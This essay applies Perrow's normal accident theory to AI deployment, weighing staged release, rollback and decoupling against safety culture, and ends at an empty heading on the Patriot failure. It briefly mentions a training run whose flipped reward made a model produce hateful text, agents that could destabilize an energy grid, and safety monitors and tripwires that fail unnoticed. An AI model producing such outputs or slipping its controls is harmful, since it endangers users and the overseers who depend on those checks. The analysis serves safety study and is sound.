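# Staged release, rollback and decoupling in AI deployment as alternatives to safety culture

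## Tight coupling and how AI models reach their users

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* to explain why serious failures recur in technologies that people have tried hard to make safe. He argued that in some systems small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and that extra care, training and safety devices cannot prevent every such accident. He therefore preferred redesigning or abandoning those systems to urging the people in them to be careful.

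Companies that run AI models have tools that resemble this kind of redesign. They can release a new model to a few users first, return everyone to an earlier version, or switch a model off. Researchers and developers disagree about how much these tools can improve safety and how much safety still depends on the habits of the organization using them. The answer depends on what Perrow meant by complexity and coupling, and on what lies between a model and its user.

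### Perrow's two dimensions

The theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped as steam, but the control room instruments showed the valve shut. The plant had no gauge for the water level over the core, so the operators relied on a different gauge, which read high, and cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted, though the release of radioactivity was small and had no detectable effect on health.

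In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, Perrow counts four failures behind the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of these failures, but together they produced misleading readings, and operators who followed their training made matters worse.

Perrow's explanation rests on two properties, interactive complexity and coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is more complex in this sense than an assembly line, where a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part forces a change in another. Tight coupling leaves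 no slack, so operators lack the time and alternatives that loose coupling would give them. Under the practical tests in the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a system is complex if no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action, and tightly coupled if a process must finish within a certain time once it has begun.

Since a system can have either property without the other, Perrow arranged technologies on a chart with four corners:

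| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport, dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities |

A university is full of unexpected interactions, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, so the failure of one part may cause others to fail, but engineers can understand what happened. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and each property makes the other worse. Operators need time to work out what is going wrong in a complex system, and tight coupling takes that time away. Fast, invariable processes also need decisions from the top, where someone can see the whole system, but only people close to the equipment can make sense of odd interactions among small faults.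 Perrow doubted that any organization could be centralized and decentralized at once.

Perrow used "normal accident" (or "system accident") only for accidents caused by unforeseen interactions of faults, which he held to be rare. He excluded Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because he judged that they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. He counted Three Mile Island as a normal accident, but *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) adds that the plant's staff had for years handled minor anomalies with improvised workarounds, until practice had drifted so far from written procedure that the operators could not respond correctly. This explanation complements Perrow's, but it attributes part of the accident to habits, which a better valve would not have changed.

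### From weights to agents

A chatbot user interacts with more than a model. The best-known chatbots use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and which users reach over a network. At the centre of the system are the weights, the numbers that define the model. Only the developer can change a hosted model's weights, and developers tend to replace them rather than edit them in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in its customer guide *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model name stay the same and that any update gets a new name. Replacing the weights can take days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company put an updated GPT-4o into its chatbot, ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

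The weights run on serving computers, which the provider's engineers can alter at any time. Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and tries to make the answers equally good on all of them. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the serving systems made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One misrouted requests, affecting 16% of those sent to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted output on some of the Google chips. The third came from the compiler, the software that translates a model's operations for the chip, and affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Because each bug had different symptoms on different machines, users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

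Before a conversation starts, the model also receives standing instructions called the system prompt, which is probably the quickest layer to change. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who announced that a new system prompt had gone out the night before as a first fix for GPT-4o's excessive flattery. But such a fix doesn't reach every user. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's updates apply only to its own apps. Customers who connect their own software to the model write their own instructions.

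Classifiers are smaller models that check requests or answers and block some of them. The provider controls them and can adjust them without changing the main model's weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers were so broad that they diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. Simpler changes are faster. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that when users objected that Fable 5 was covertly giving weaker help with some AI research, Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible starting that week. Classifiers can also obscure which model a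 user is dealing with, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them.

Other companies' software reaches a hosted model through a programming interface, or API, and the provider decides which models are available, under which names and for how long. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude on their own platforms, where they set their own retirement dates. Some model names are aliases for other models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to gpt-5.6-sol. If a provider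 points an alias at a different model, its customers' products change without the customers doing anything.

The products built on a model form a further layer, and their makers change it constantly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse for some users in March and April 2026 while the API worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

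- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the model lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which combined badly with other instructions and hurt the quality of the code. The company removed it on April 20.

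The March 26 bug is a small-scale example of interactive complexity. It lay where three parts of the system met, and it got past human reviewers and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The bug annoyed programmers, which is far less serious than a reactor meltdown.

Agents are the outermost layer. In an agent, a model works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. The agent's maker chooses the tools. The user or employer decides which accounts and files the agent may access, and can usually restrict that access immediately.

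Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy controls all these layers. That person can retrain the weights, rewrite the system prompt and leave out the classifiers. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation. This loosens the coupling in one respect, since a mistake on the developer's servers cannot break a product that runs on its own copy. With a hosted model, one company controls most of the layers, so both its corrections and its errors reach everyone quickly.

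### Where AI sits on the chart

Perrow's chart did not include software, although Perrow later named software failures among the likely new sources of such accidents. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy added AI to the chart in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They judged the AI of the time complex but not yet tightly coupled, and expected future models to be both. They considered it complex because nobody can inspect the intermediate work. Developers could check each step of older translation programs, but a neural network does the whole job in one pass. They thought coupling was not yet tight because few systems fed one model's output into another. They also noted that AI, unlike reactors, is easily available. Many models run on ordinary hardware, so the possible points of failure are spread across the world.

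In their essay, Bianchi and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a confirmation of the theory, although Perrow excluded that accident. They also call voice assistants tightly coupled to credit cards and other services a few pages after denying that AI models are tightly coupled. Despite these weaknesses, their forecast was clear, and the fact behind their claim that AI models were not yet tightly coupled has changed.

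AI agents tighten the coupling between a model's output and its effects. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and included only those that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could write to a computer. Developers launched 24 of the 30, or gave them major new agent features, in 2024 and 2025. The index points out that a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. In Perrow's terms, the person reading the chatbot's answer provided slack. Bianchi and colleagues had proposed keeping that slack in cars controlled by language models by having a screen ask the user to confirm each operation.

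Agents also pass work to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an error that would stay isolated in a single agent can spread when the next agent accepts it as valid input, often unchecked because agents tend to lose track of the overall task. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives an example in which agents bidding in an energy market could overburden the control software and then destabilize the physical equipment.

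Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so one fault can appear in many products at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the phrase "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. Under Perrow's more exact scheme, a shared dependency is a source of complexity because it connects parts that look separate. Coupling becomes tight only if the products have no substitute ready when the shared model fails.

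Some writers already group AI with nuclear plants and space missions, as Reason magazine did in *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*. One of its examples is the property website Zillow, which bought 27,000 homes with the help of a pricing algorithm, had sold only 17,000 by November 2021, and wrote off $304 million. A company that commits its money on an algorithm's forecasts is tightly coupled to that algorithm, unlike a student who asks a chatbot for a summary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions in it. Perrow came to a similar view after the turn of the year 2000, when many computers failed but the failures stayed isolated. On this evidence, AI is complex nearly everywhere, but its coupling ranges from loose, for a chatbot whose answers a person reads, to tight, for agents that act on live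 systems without approval. Since 2023, more of its uses have moved toward tight coupling.

### Names for the measures

A staged release gives a new model to successively wider groups over weeks or months. A gradual rollout sends an update to a small share of users first and raises the share over hours or days. After the trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to use gradual rollouts more. A rollback returns users to an earlier version of a model or its settings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A withdrawal removes access to a model for some or all users. A patch corrects a fault without replacing the model, for instance through new instructions or a new filter. Isolation limits what a failing component can reach. A fallback is a second model or procedure that takes over when the first is unavailable or blocked. For example, Anthropic built an option that lets developers automatically send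 requests blocked by Fable 5's classifiers to the older Opus 4.8.

Safety culture is the set of habits and priorities that an organization's members share about safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists redundancy, constant training and a strong culture of vigilance among the traits of organizations that have run hazardous technologies for long periods without a major accident.

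## The case for changing the system instead of the culture

Perrow thought that care helped, but his argument concerns the accidents that remain after everyone has done their best. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry started a new training program, improved its equipment and changed the design of some plants. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow called these steps useful but minor. Three decades later, after the disaster at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Perrow (2011) still held that regulation, training and mindfulness could always do more, but that some complex systems were too dangerous to exist. In *Accidents, Normal*, he remarks that the people running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard, but his alarm came from the thought that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had.

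### Why appeals to care fall short

Perrow's case against exhortation begins with production pressure, the demand for more output, sooner and at lower cost. A safety campaign leaves the causes of that demand in place, so the demand outlasts the campaign. The wreck of the oil tanker Torrey Canyon shows what this pressure can do to a careful person. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a collection of extracts from the later edition of Perrow's book, includes the story. The captain was experienced and meticulous. British Petroleum's agent had told him that if he missed high water at the port in Wales, he would have to wait five days for the next suitable tide. He also needed about four hours in calm water to pump oil between tanks, which would raise the ship by two inches. So he took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands at full speed to save six hours. Fishing boats delayed his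 last turn, and he overshot the channel. When he ordered the wheel hard left, nothing happened, because he had left the steering on automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

Perrow thought the schedule not only made the captain hasty but also put the ship closer to rocks and other boats and left him no time to correct a mistake. This moved the ship toward the complex and tightly coupled corner of Perrow's chart. Reminding the captain to be careful would not have changed the tides or the cost of five idle days.

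Perrow himself points out a limit to this part of the argument, which is that in the purest kind of normal accident there is no production pressure and nobody does anything seriously wrong. Pressure matters because it causes more small failures, which have more chances to combine. It also causes plenty of ordinary, preventable accidents. And it can weaken structural protections as well as good habits, since a company in a hurry can shorten a staged release as easily as it can skip a training course. Production pressure is therefore a reason to distrust habits, but it is a reason to prefer structure only where the structure is harder to remove than the habits.

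People can also have the right priorities and still be overruled. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers pounded tables and raised their voices against the launch, and were told to think like managers. One influential account holds that NASA had gradually come to treat departures from safe procedure as normal. Perrow replied to this cultural explanation in the 1999 afterword that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power."

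The sociologist Susan Silbey makes a broader version of this complaint in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). References to safety culture in popular and academic writing grew more than fourfold between 2000 and 2007. Silbey argues that talk of safety culture often places responsibility on the workers with the least authority and hides conflicts of interest inside the organization. In her view, it also often makes dangerous systems look manageable, so nobody discusses doing without them. Perrow saw the same thing in accident investigations. If investigators can blame the operators, the company needs only better-trained operators and can leave the system as it is.

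The appeal to power is also a problem for the structural view, because somebody has to impose the new structure. As *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* points out, Perrow was pessimistic about government regulators, and he attributed their failures to the influence of the industries they oversee and hardly at all to coupling. If powerful companies can resist calls for a better culture, they can presumably also resist calls for a slower and less profitable system.

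### Central control and local judgment

An organization free of commercial pressure would still face the conflict between central and local control. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011) of *Normal Accidents* describes this conflict as two demands on operators. They must avoid any action whose consequences nobody has analyzed, so engineers write procedures for them to follow. They must also respond correctly to situations the designers never imagined, for which no procedure exists. Training operators to meet one demand better may make them worse at meeting the other.

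A rival school, high reliability theory, studies organizations that run hazardous technologies with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists remedies such as giving authority to the people nearest the danger, recruiting people who will uphold a strong safety culture, training constantly and learning from near misses. Some of the school's researchers believe a strong enough culture lets an organization be centralized and decentralized at once. Their best-known examples are air traffic control and aircraft carriers.

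These examples are weaker than they look. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handoffs between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. A carrier's crew can delay or divert aircraft in peacetime. The high reliability researchers themselves described people who knew almost everything technical about their work, which hardly fits Perrow's definition of interactive complexity. Perrow adds in *Accidents, Normal* that air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. He also came to doubt what controllers had told him about their priorities. The journalist William Langewiesche found that they judged themselves mainly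 by how efficiently they filled landing slots, with safety as a constraint. Air traffic control therefore seems to owe a good part of its safety record to the distance between planes.

Perrow called the combination of obedience and judgment "difficult, and perhaps impossible," which leaves open that a culture could supply both. The dilemma arises only when a system is both highly complex and tightly coupled at the same moment. Perrow insisted that both properties are matters of degree, and that planned, visible interactions predominate in even the most complex systems. Staff can handle most incidents by the book. They can work through the rare strange one if the process can be delayed, and if it can't be delayed but everyone understands it, central orders are enough. Organizations can also sometimes divide decisions between central control and local staff. Perrow describes chemical plant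 operators who loosened the coupling themselves by overriding the automatic controls and shutting down affected sections by hand.

Most uses of hosted AI models are not extreme enough to make the dilemma unavoidable. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning, and they had that long because the product kept working, if badly. Rollback eases the dilemma further, since the person who orders it doesn't need to understand the fault. Reactor operators have no option as simple. Piccard notes that after a successful emergency shutdown the fuel keeps producing heat, which the plant must remove for days. But some AI systems come close to Perrow's worst case. When automated systems trade with or fight each other at machine speed, neither a manager nor an engineer on the spot has time to work out what is happening.

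### Traits of coupling and ways to loosen it

If the dilemma is severe only in tightly coupled systems, the natural response is to loosen the coupling. Perrow broke coupling down into six traits. The table lists these beside measures AI companies can take.

| Trait | Tight coupling | Loose coupling | Nearest deployment measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can wait | Gradual rollout or staged release, which leaves time before the next group gets the change |
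| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable | Shipping changes separately, so that engineers can undo them in any order |
| Methods | Only one way to reach the goal | Several ways | Rollback to an earlier version that still works |
| Slack | Few spare supplies, machines or people | Spare resources | Usage limits, which hold demand below capacity or cap what an agent can do |
| Buffers | Only those that designers planned | Others turn up by luck | Isolation of components from each other |
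| Substitutes | Few, and planned in advance | Others turn up by luck | Fallback to a second model or procedure |

Perrow drew up this list for factories, power plants and public agencies. The last column is an interpretation, and it fits some rows better than others.

Gradual rollout is the clearest match, but it slows only the spread of a change from one group of users to the next, not what the model does for each user. An agent with permission to delete files will delete them just as fast for the first 1% of customers as for everyone. The benefit is that fewer people are exposed, and Perrow had a good argument for why that matters. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None was, because other conditions were missing, such as a dangerous wind direction or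 a dense population nearby. Similarly, limiting a model to a few users may prevent a disaster even when the fault still occurs.

The rows on buffers and substitutes fit less well. Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems have only the backups that somebody planned in advance, while people in loosely coupled systems can also improvise. At Three Mile Island the staff used two pumps to cool the core, though neither was built for that job. One soon failed and the other ran for days, but Perrow thought such opportunities were rare in a tightly coupled plant. A fallback model configured beforehand is a planned substitute, so it helps with the failures its designers expected but doesn't make the system loosely coupled in Perrow's full sense. The system is much closer to that if a customer can switch to another company's model or have an employee do the work for a week.

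Loose coupling also has a drawback. In a passage on safety devices, *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* notes that designers who expect people to improvise their way out of trouble tend to leave out even obvious protections. Developers could make the same mistake with rollback, testing a model less thoroughly because they can always roll it back.

### Recommendations for AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, supports several of the same measures with a different argument. Maas argues that AI systems are opaque, so operators may not recognize a near miss and therefore cannot learn from it. The systems are also often fast and networked, which makes errors hard to stop in time. The people who build and run them have goals other than safety, and a developer facing a deadline may find it inconvenient to report a small anomaly. Competition makes these problems worse.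 Maas allows for exceptions where human institutions slow the process down. For example, a biased algorithm that advises on prison sentences does harm, but courts act on its output slowly enough for someone to look for errors.

From this analysis Maas derives a list of proposals:

- reduce either the coupling or the opacity of a system
- limit its autonomy or speed outside the environment it was built for
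- encourage variety among AI systems, so that they do not all fail together
- push organizations to share incident reports and good practice
- fund research on explaining what AI systems do.

Maas calls these ideas largely speculative, and the paper tests none of them. They are also not purely structural, because sharing incident reports depends on people's willingness to admit mistakes, which is close to what most writers mean by safety culture.

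In 2018, Maas considered many AI systems tightly coupled, while Bianchi and colleagues thought in 2023 that AI models were not yet tightly coupled. Maas was thinking of financial trading, cybersecurity and the battlefield, and Bianchi and colleagues mostly of language software. Both views can be right, because coupling depends on what people connect a model to.

Bianchi and colleagues add easy availability and incompleteness to Perrow's dimensions. Incompleteness means that AI works only up to a certain level of accuracy, which helps explain why they want a confirmation screen in a car controlled by a language model. The model would need a connection to the brakes, steering and accelerator, and neither the model nor the driving software is fully reliable. Unlike rollouts and rollbacks, which act on the link between a developer and its users, the confirmation screen acts on the link between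 a single output and its effect, which matters more for agents.

Requiring a person's approval works only if the process can wait and the person checks each request. A driver can confirm a change of destination, but a car that asked permission before braking for a child would be more dangerous. Maas cites the Patriot air defense system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, as a case where operators with the power to refuse may approve a machine's wrong decision out of habit. A driver who presses "yes" forty times a day may offer no more protection than those operators. Maas warns that a person in this position can end up mainly as someone to blame.

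### When safety devices cause accidents

Perrow had little faith in adding more safety devices, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system in its own way. The Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the coolant. As Dulac and colleagues recount, engineers had installed that piece as an extra safety feature. A short circuit in a testing device drained one of the Ranger probes of power before it reached the moon. Perrow also describes how the US missile warning system continually sent test messages to confirm that its lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two, and command posts received a false warning of a Soviet attack.

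According to *Accidents, Normal*, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal and found that normal accident theory explained them better than high reliability theory did. He later argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. Maas expects the same problem in AI with performance monitors, automatic fail-safes and tripwires, which can break without anyone noticing, make a problem harder to locate and encourage users to take more risks.

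This objection applies to some measures in the table more than others. During a gradual rollout, two versions of a product are live at once, so engineers must work out which version each complaint concerns. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the Claude Code bug in this way. A fallback needs software to decide when to switch, and that software can make mistakes. Withholding a permission from an agent, by contrast, removes a connection and adds almost nothing. Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, but his encyclopedia article recommends removing links. He complains there that nuclear plants store spent fuel in pools on top of the reactor, where a power failure could set it off, without any engineering need to do so. On this reasoning, developers should prefer measures that remove connections, and should treat a new filter or monitor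 as a possible source of accidents as well as a protection.

### Abandon, restrict or improve

Decoupling was never Perrow's only prescription. He sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by the cost of the alternatives, and *Book Review* gives the three classes that resulted:

- **Abandon:** high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives. Perrow put nuclear power and nuclear weapons here.
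- **Restrict:** somewhat less risky, or harder to replace. The examples are some marine transport and DNA research.
- **Tolerate and improve:** low risk, or very costly to replace. Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highways belong here, and modest effort can make them safer.

He counted a system as potentially catastrophic only if it could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. In a later book, *The Next Catastrophe*, he settled for a more modest aim, to "reduce the size of the targets" so that disasters do less harm. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology (*Risky business*) doubts that even this is achievable unless governments regulate more vigorously.

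Bianchi and colleagues mention only abandonment and redesign, and they reject abandonment in one sentence, arguing that hopes for a better future usually rest on improved AI. That may be fair for AI as a whole, but it settles little about particular uses. A chatbot that helps people write letters has almost no potential for catastrophe in Perrow's sense, and belongs among the things to tolerate and improve. Agents that bid in an energy market have more, because they could destabilize the grid. A language model with access to a car's brakes may offer little that buttons and ordinary software do not. If so, Perrow's scheme favors leaving the model disconnected from the brakes, however valuable language models are elsewhere. The case for decoupling is strongest for uses between these extremes, which are dangerous enough to justify the effort and valuable enough to keep.

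Changing a system to make it safer can also make it less efficient. Perrow notes that Canada's reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American design came from the nuclear navy, where it was smaller and safer, and power companies scaled it up to save money. Perrow saw no clear way to resolve the conflict between central and local control except a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency. An AI company similarly loses sales and leaves hardware idle when it holds back a finished model for weeks, keeps an old one running and denies its agents useful permissions.

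## The case that engineering controls depend on the organization

Someone in the company has to decide that these controls are worth their drawbacks. A rollback starts when an employee notices a fault, and it goes ahead only if a manager accepts the loss. Two groups of researchers therefore think Perrow's account leaves out too much. High reliability researchers study the people who run a hazardous system, while safety engineers study everything that controls it, from valves to managers and regulators.

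### Habits that keep hazardous systems safe

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators argue that constant training, open reporting of mistakes and deference to expertise let an organization run a hazardous system for decades with almost no accidents. Roberts proposed counting how often an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it "high-reliability" if the count reached tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organization still in business would qualify, since something could go wrong at every second of the day.

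An early application to AI came from Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, who describes five habits of these organizations:

- They take a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They hire people with different backgrounds, so that someone will doubt the first explanation of an odd event.
- They keep a small group watching whether the system behaves as its inputs would predict.
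- They practice improvising with the tools they have.
- They let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms. Police at such an event can have a person check every alarm, but an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time for that. Dietterich therefore doubts that any organization could safely use face recognition in body cameras for that situation. Although Dietterich supports high reliability theory, this conclusion restricts the technology where, in Perrow's terms, coupling is tight and the process cannot wait.

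Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply the theory to AI developers. They accept that accidents in complex systems are inevitable and want companies to keep them from growing into catastrophes. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers cleaning up code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used in training. A model meant to write uplifting text produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody halted the training. Halting a training run is technically easy, but it depends on someone noticing the problem.

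They draw on both schools, recommending staged release and loose coupling along with a chief risk officer and an audit team that reports to the board. They also warn that high reliability practices are not a panacea. In their fictional example, a company's risk officer thinks its safeguards against hacking are too weak. A hacker uses the model to attack a bank and fails. The company successfully patches that one kind of help, but the quick fix also gives the executives an excuse to change nothing else, and they later cite it as a reason not to delay the next model.

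Later writers are more careful about what culture can do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) repeats Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. It argues that a good culture makes it acceptable for a junior engineer to object, but that the objection changes the outcome only if the company has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. For instance, OpenAI's testers were free to voice doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company launched it anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors judge whether a developer has both written policies and a culture of actively searching for hidden faults. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) asks safety researchers to adopt the same preoccupation with failure.

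This case rests on analogy with other industries, and a follower of Perrow would call the analogy poor. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews ran loosely coupled systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the technology barely changed, so people could learn from experience, and that safety was their main job or close to it. Neither is true of AI companies. Within about six weeks, Anthropic made the three changes that harmed Claude Code, and it also has products to sell.

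Specialists in the theory also see limits to where it applies. Bourrier (2011) notes that the label originally covered only organizations strictly required never to fail, and calls today's looser use a corruption of that meaning. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the first studies looked at units such as an aircraft carrier's flight operations, which may not represent the whole organization.

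Leveson and colleagues found only one organization where safety clearly came first, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which keeps submarine hulls watertight. In 45 years the Navy lost no submarine in the program to a hull failure. But safety and performance seldom conflict in this program, because a flooded submarine cannot complete its mission. The Navy also does not have to compete for customers.

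### Local decisions and safe states

As Williams and Yampolskiy explain it, high reliability theorists answer Perrow's dilemma about central and local control by proposing to decentralize decisions but centralize policy and culture. Leveson and colleagues reply that people making local decisions also need to know what the rest of the system is doing.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues think this works because the sailor can only move the system toward a safe state, and because there is usually little other traffic nearby. The same move is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway.

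A company can let any engineer on duty order a rollback if the earlier version has proved harmless and nothing depends on the new one. But the decision needs someone with a wider view if customers have built products around the new version, or if the old one has a security hole that the new version fixed.

### Safety as control of the whole system

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but find the two categories too coarse to predict where accidents will happen. Perrow's chart places nuclear weapons and aircraft in the high-risk corner, yet no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which is low on the chart, has always been very dangerous.

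They see two mistakes behind this. The chart ranks whole industries, although engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple a particular design. It also leaves out the hazard itself, so it cannot explain why a teddy bear factory stays safe however complicated its machinery is. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged coupling partly by how often a system had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

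Perrow's defenders can answer some of this. The theory concerns rare accidents in which faults interact, so a high death rate in mines does not refute it. Luck may also partly explain the absence of nuclear accidents, and Leveson and colleagues concede that Sagan's near misses support either reading. But the charge of circularity matters for AI, because anyone who calls a deployment tightly coupled should be able to identify the connections that make it so without waiting for an accident.

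Leveson and colleagues treat decoupling as one good measure among several. Designers can also remove a hazard, make a system easier to control, or add an interlock, which blocks a dangerous action until some condition holds. A switch that cuts the power whenever someone opens an access door is an interlock. Withholding a bank account password from an AI agent would remove a hazard. An interlock for AI deployment could be release software that blocks a model's launch until the model has passed its tests.

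Choosing among these measures requires looking at the whole system, because parts that each work perfectly can still cause an accident together. As the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded, they produced a normal burst of electrical noise. The software, following its specification, interpreted this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, causing it to crash. Leveson's method, STAMP, therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify the limits a system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. For each limit, they determine who or what enforces it and what information that person or machine needs.

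The method covers managers and governments as well as machines. Dulac and colleagues apply it to contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Canada, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory. The private companies that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials lost the information they needed to act. An AI company could lose information in a similar way if it moved user complaints to an outside contractor who never talks to the engineers able to order a rollback.

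Two years after the longer paper, Dulac and colleagues added an objection to the common view of an accident as a chain of events, which engineers can break by putting a barrier between two links. They argue that this only creates a new chain in which the barrier fails too. A classifier in front of a model is such a barrier, and its protection depends on someone maintaining it.

They also use a model of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to explain how protection weakens over time. In the model, budget cuts and launch pressure reduce safety work. Accidents do not follow immediately, so managers conclude that the cuts did no harm and cut further. One remedy they suggest is for an outside body to enforce safety standards, so that a tight schedule cannot weaken them.

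*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives examples of controls that existed but did not work when needed. In one case, protective features such as refrigeration were off. At the Texas City refinery, where an explosion and fire killed 15 workers in 2005, alarms and level sensors were out of order.

Hurrying may not even save much time. Leveson and colleagues modeled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development greatly reduced safety and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because mistakes created extra work. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. However, these results come from a simulation run by the inventors of the method. Their other applications, from missile defense to surgery, show that people can use the method, but not that it reduces accidents. *Safety III* (2026) recommends it for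 healthcare over high reliability practices, on the grounds that decades of effort have brought only limited progress there.

Several writers have brought this approach to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies it to governance, and *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, 2025) applies it to the ways people might lose control of AI systems. In the Berkman Klein Center's *ai safety category error* (2026), the engineer Jeffrey Snover argues that a model is a component, and that people should try to build safe systems around it instead of waiting for the model to become safe.

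The structural reply is that Leveson's method requires a lot of foresight. An analyst has to know in advance which limits matter, which is especially hard with something as opaque as a neural network. Dulac and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Rollback is a lifeboat in this sense. The comparison supports both sides, because a lifeboat is a physical device that does not depend on the crew's attitudes, but someone still has to maintain it and give the order to use it.

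### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

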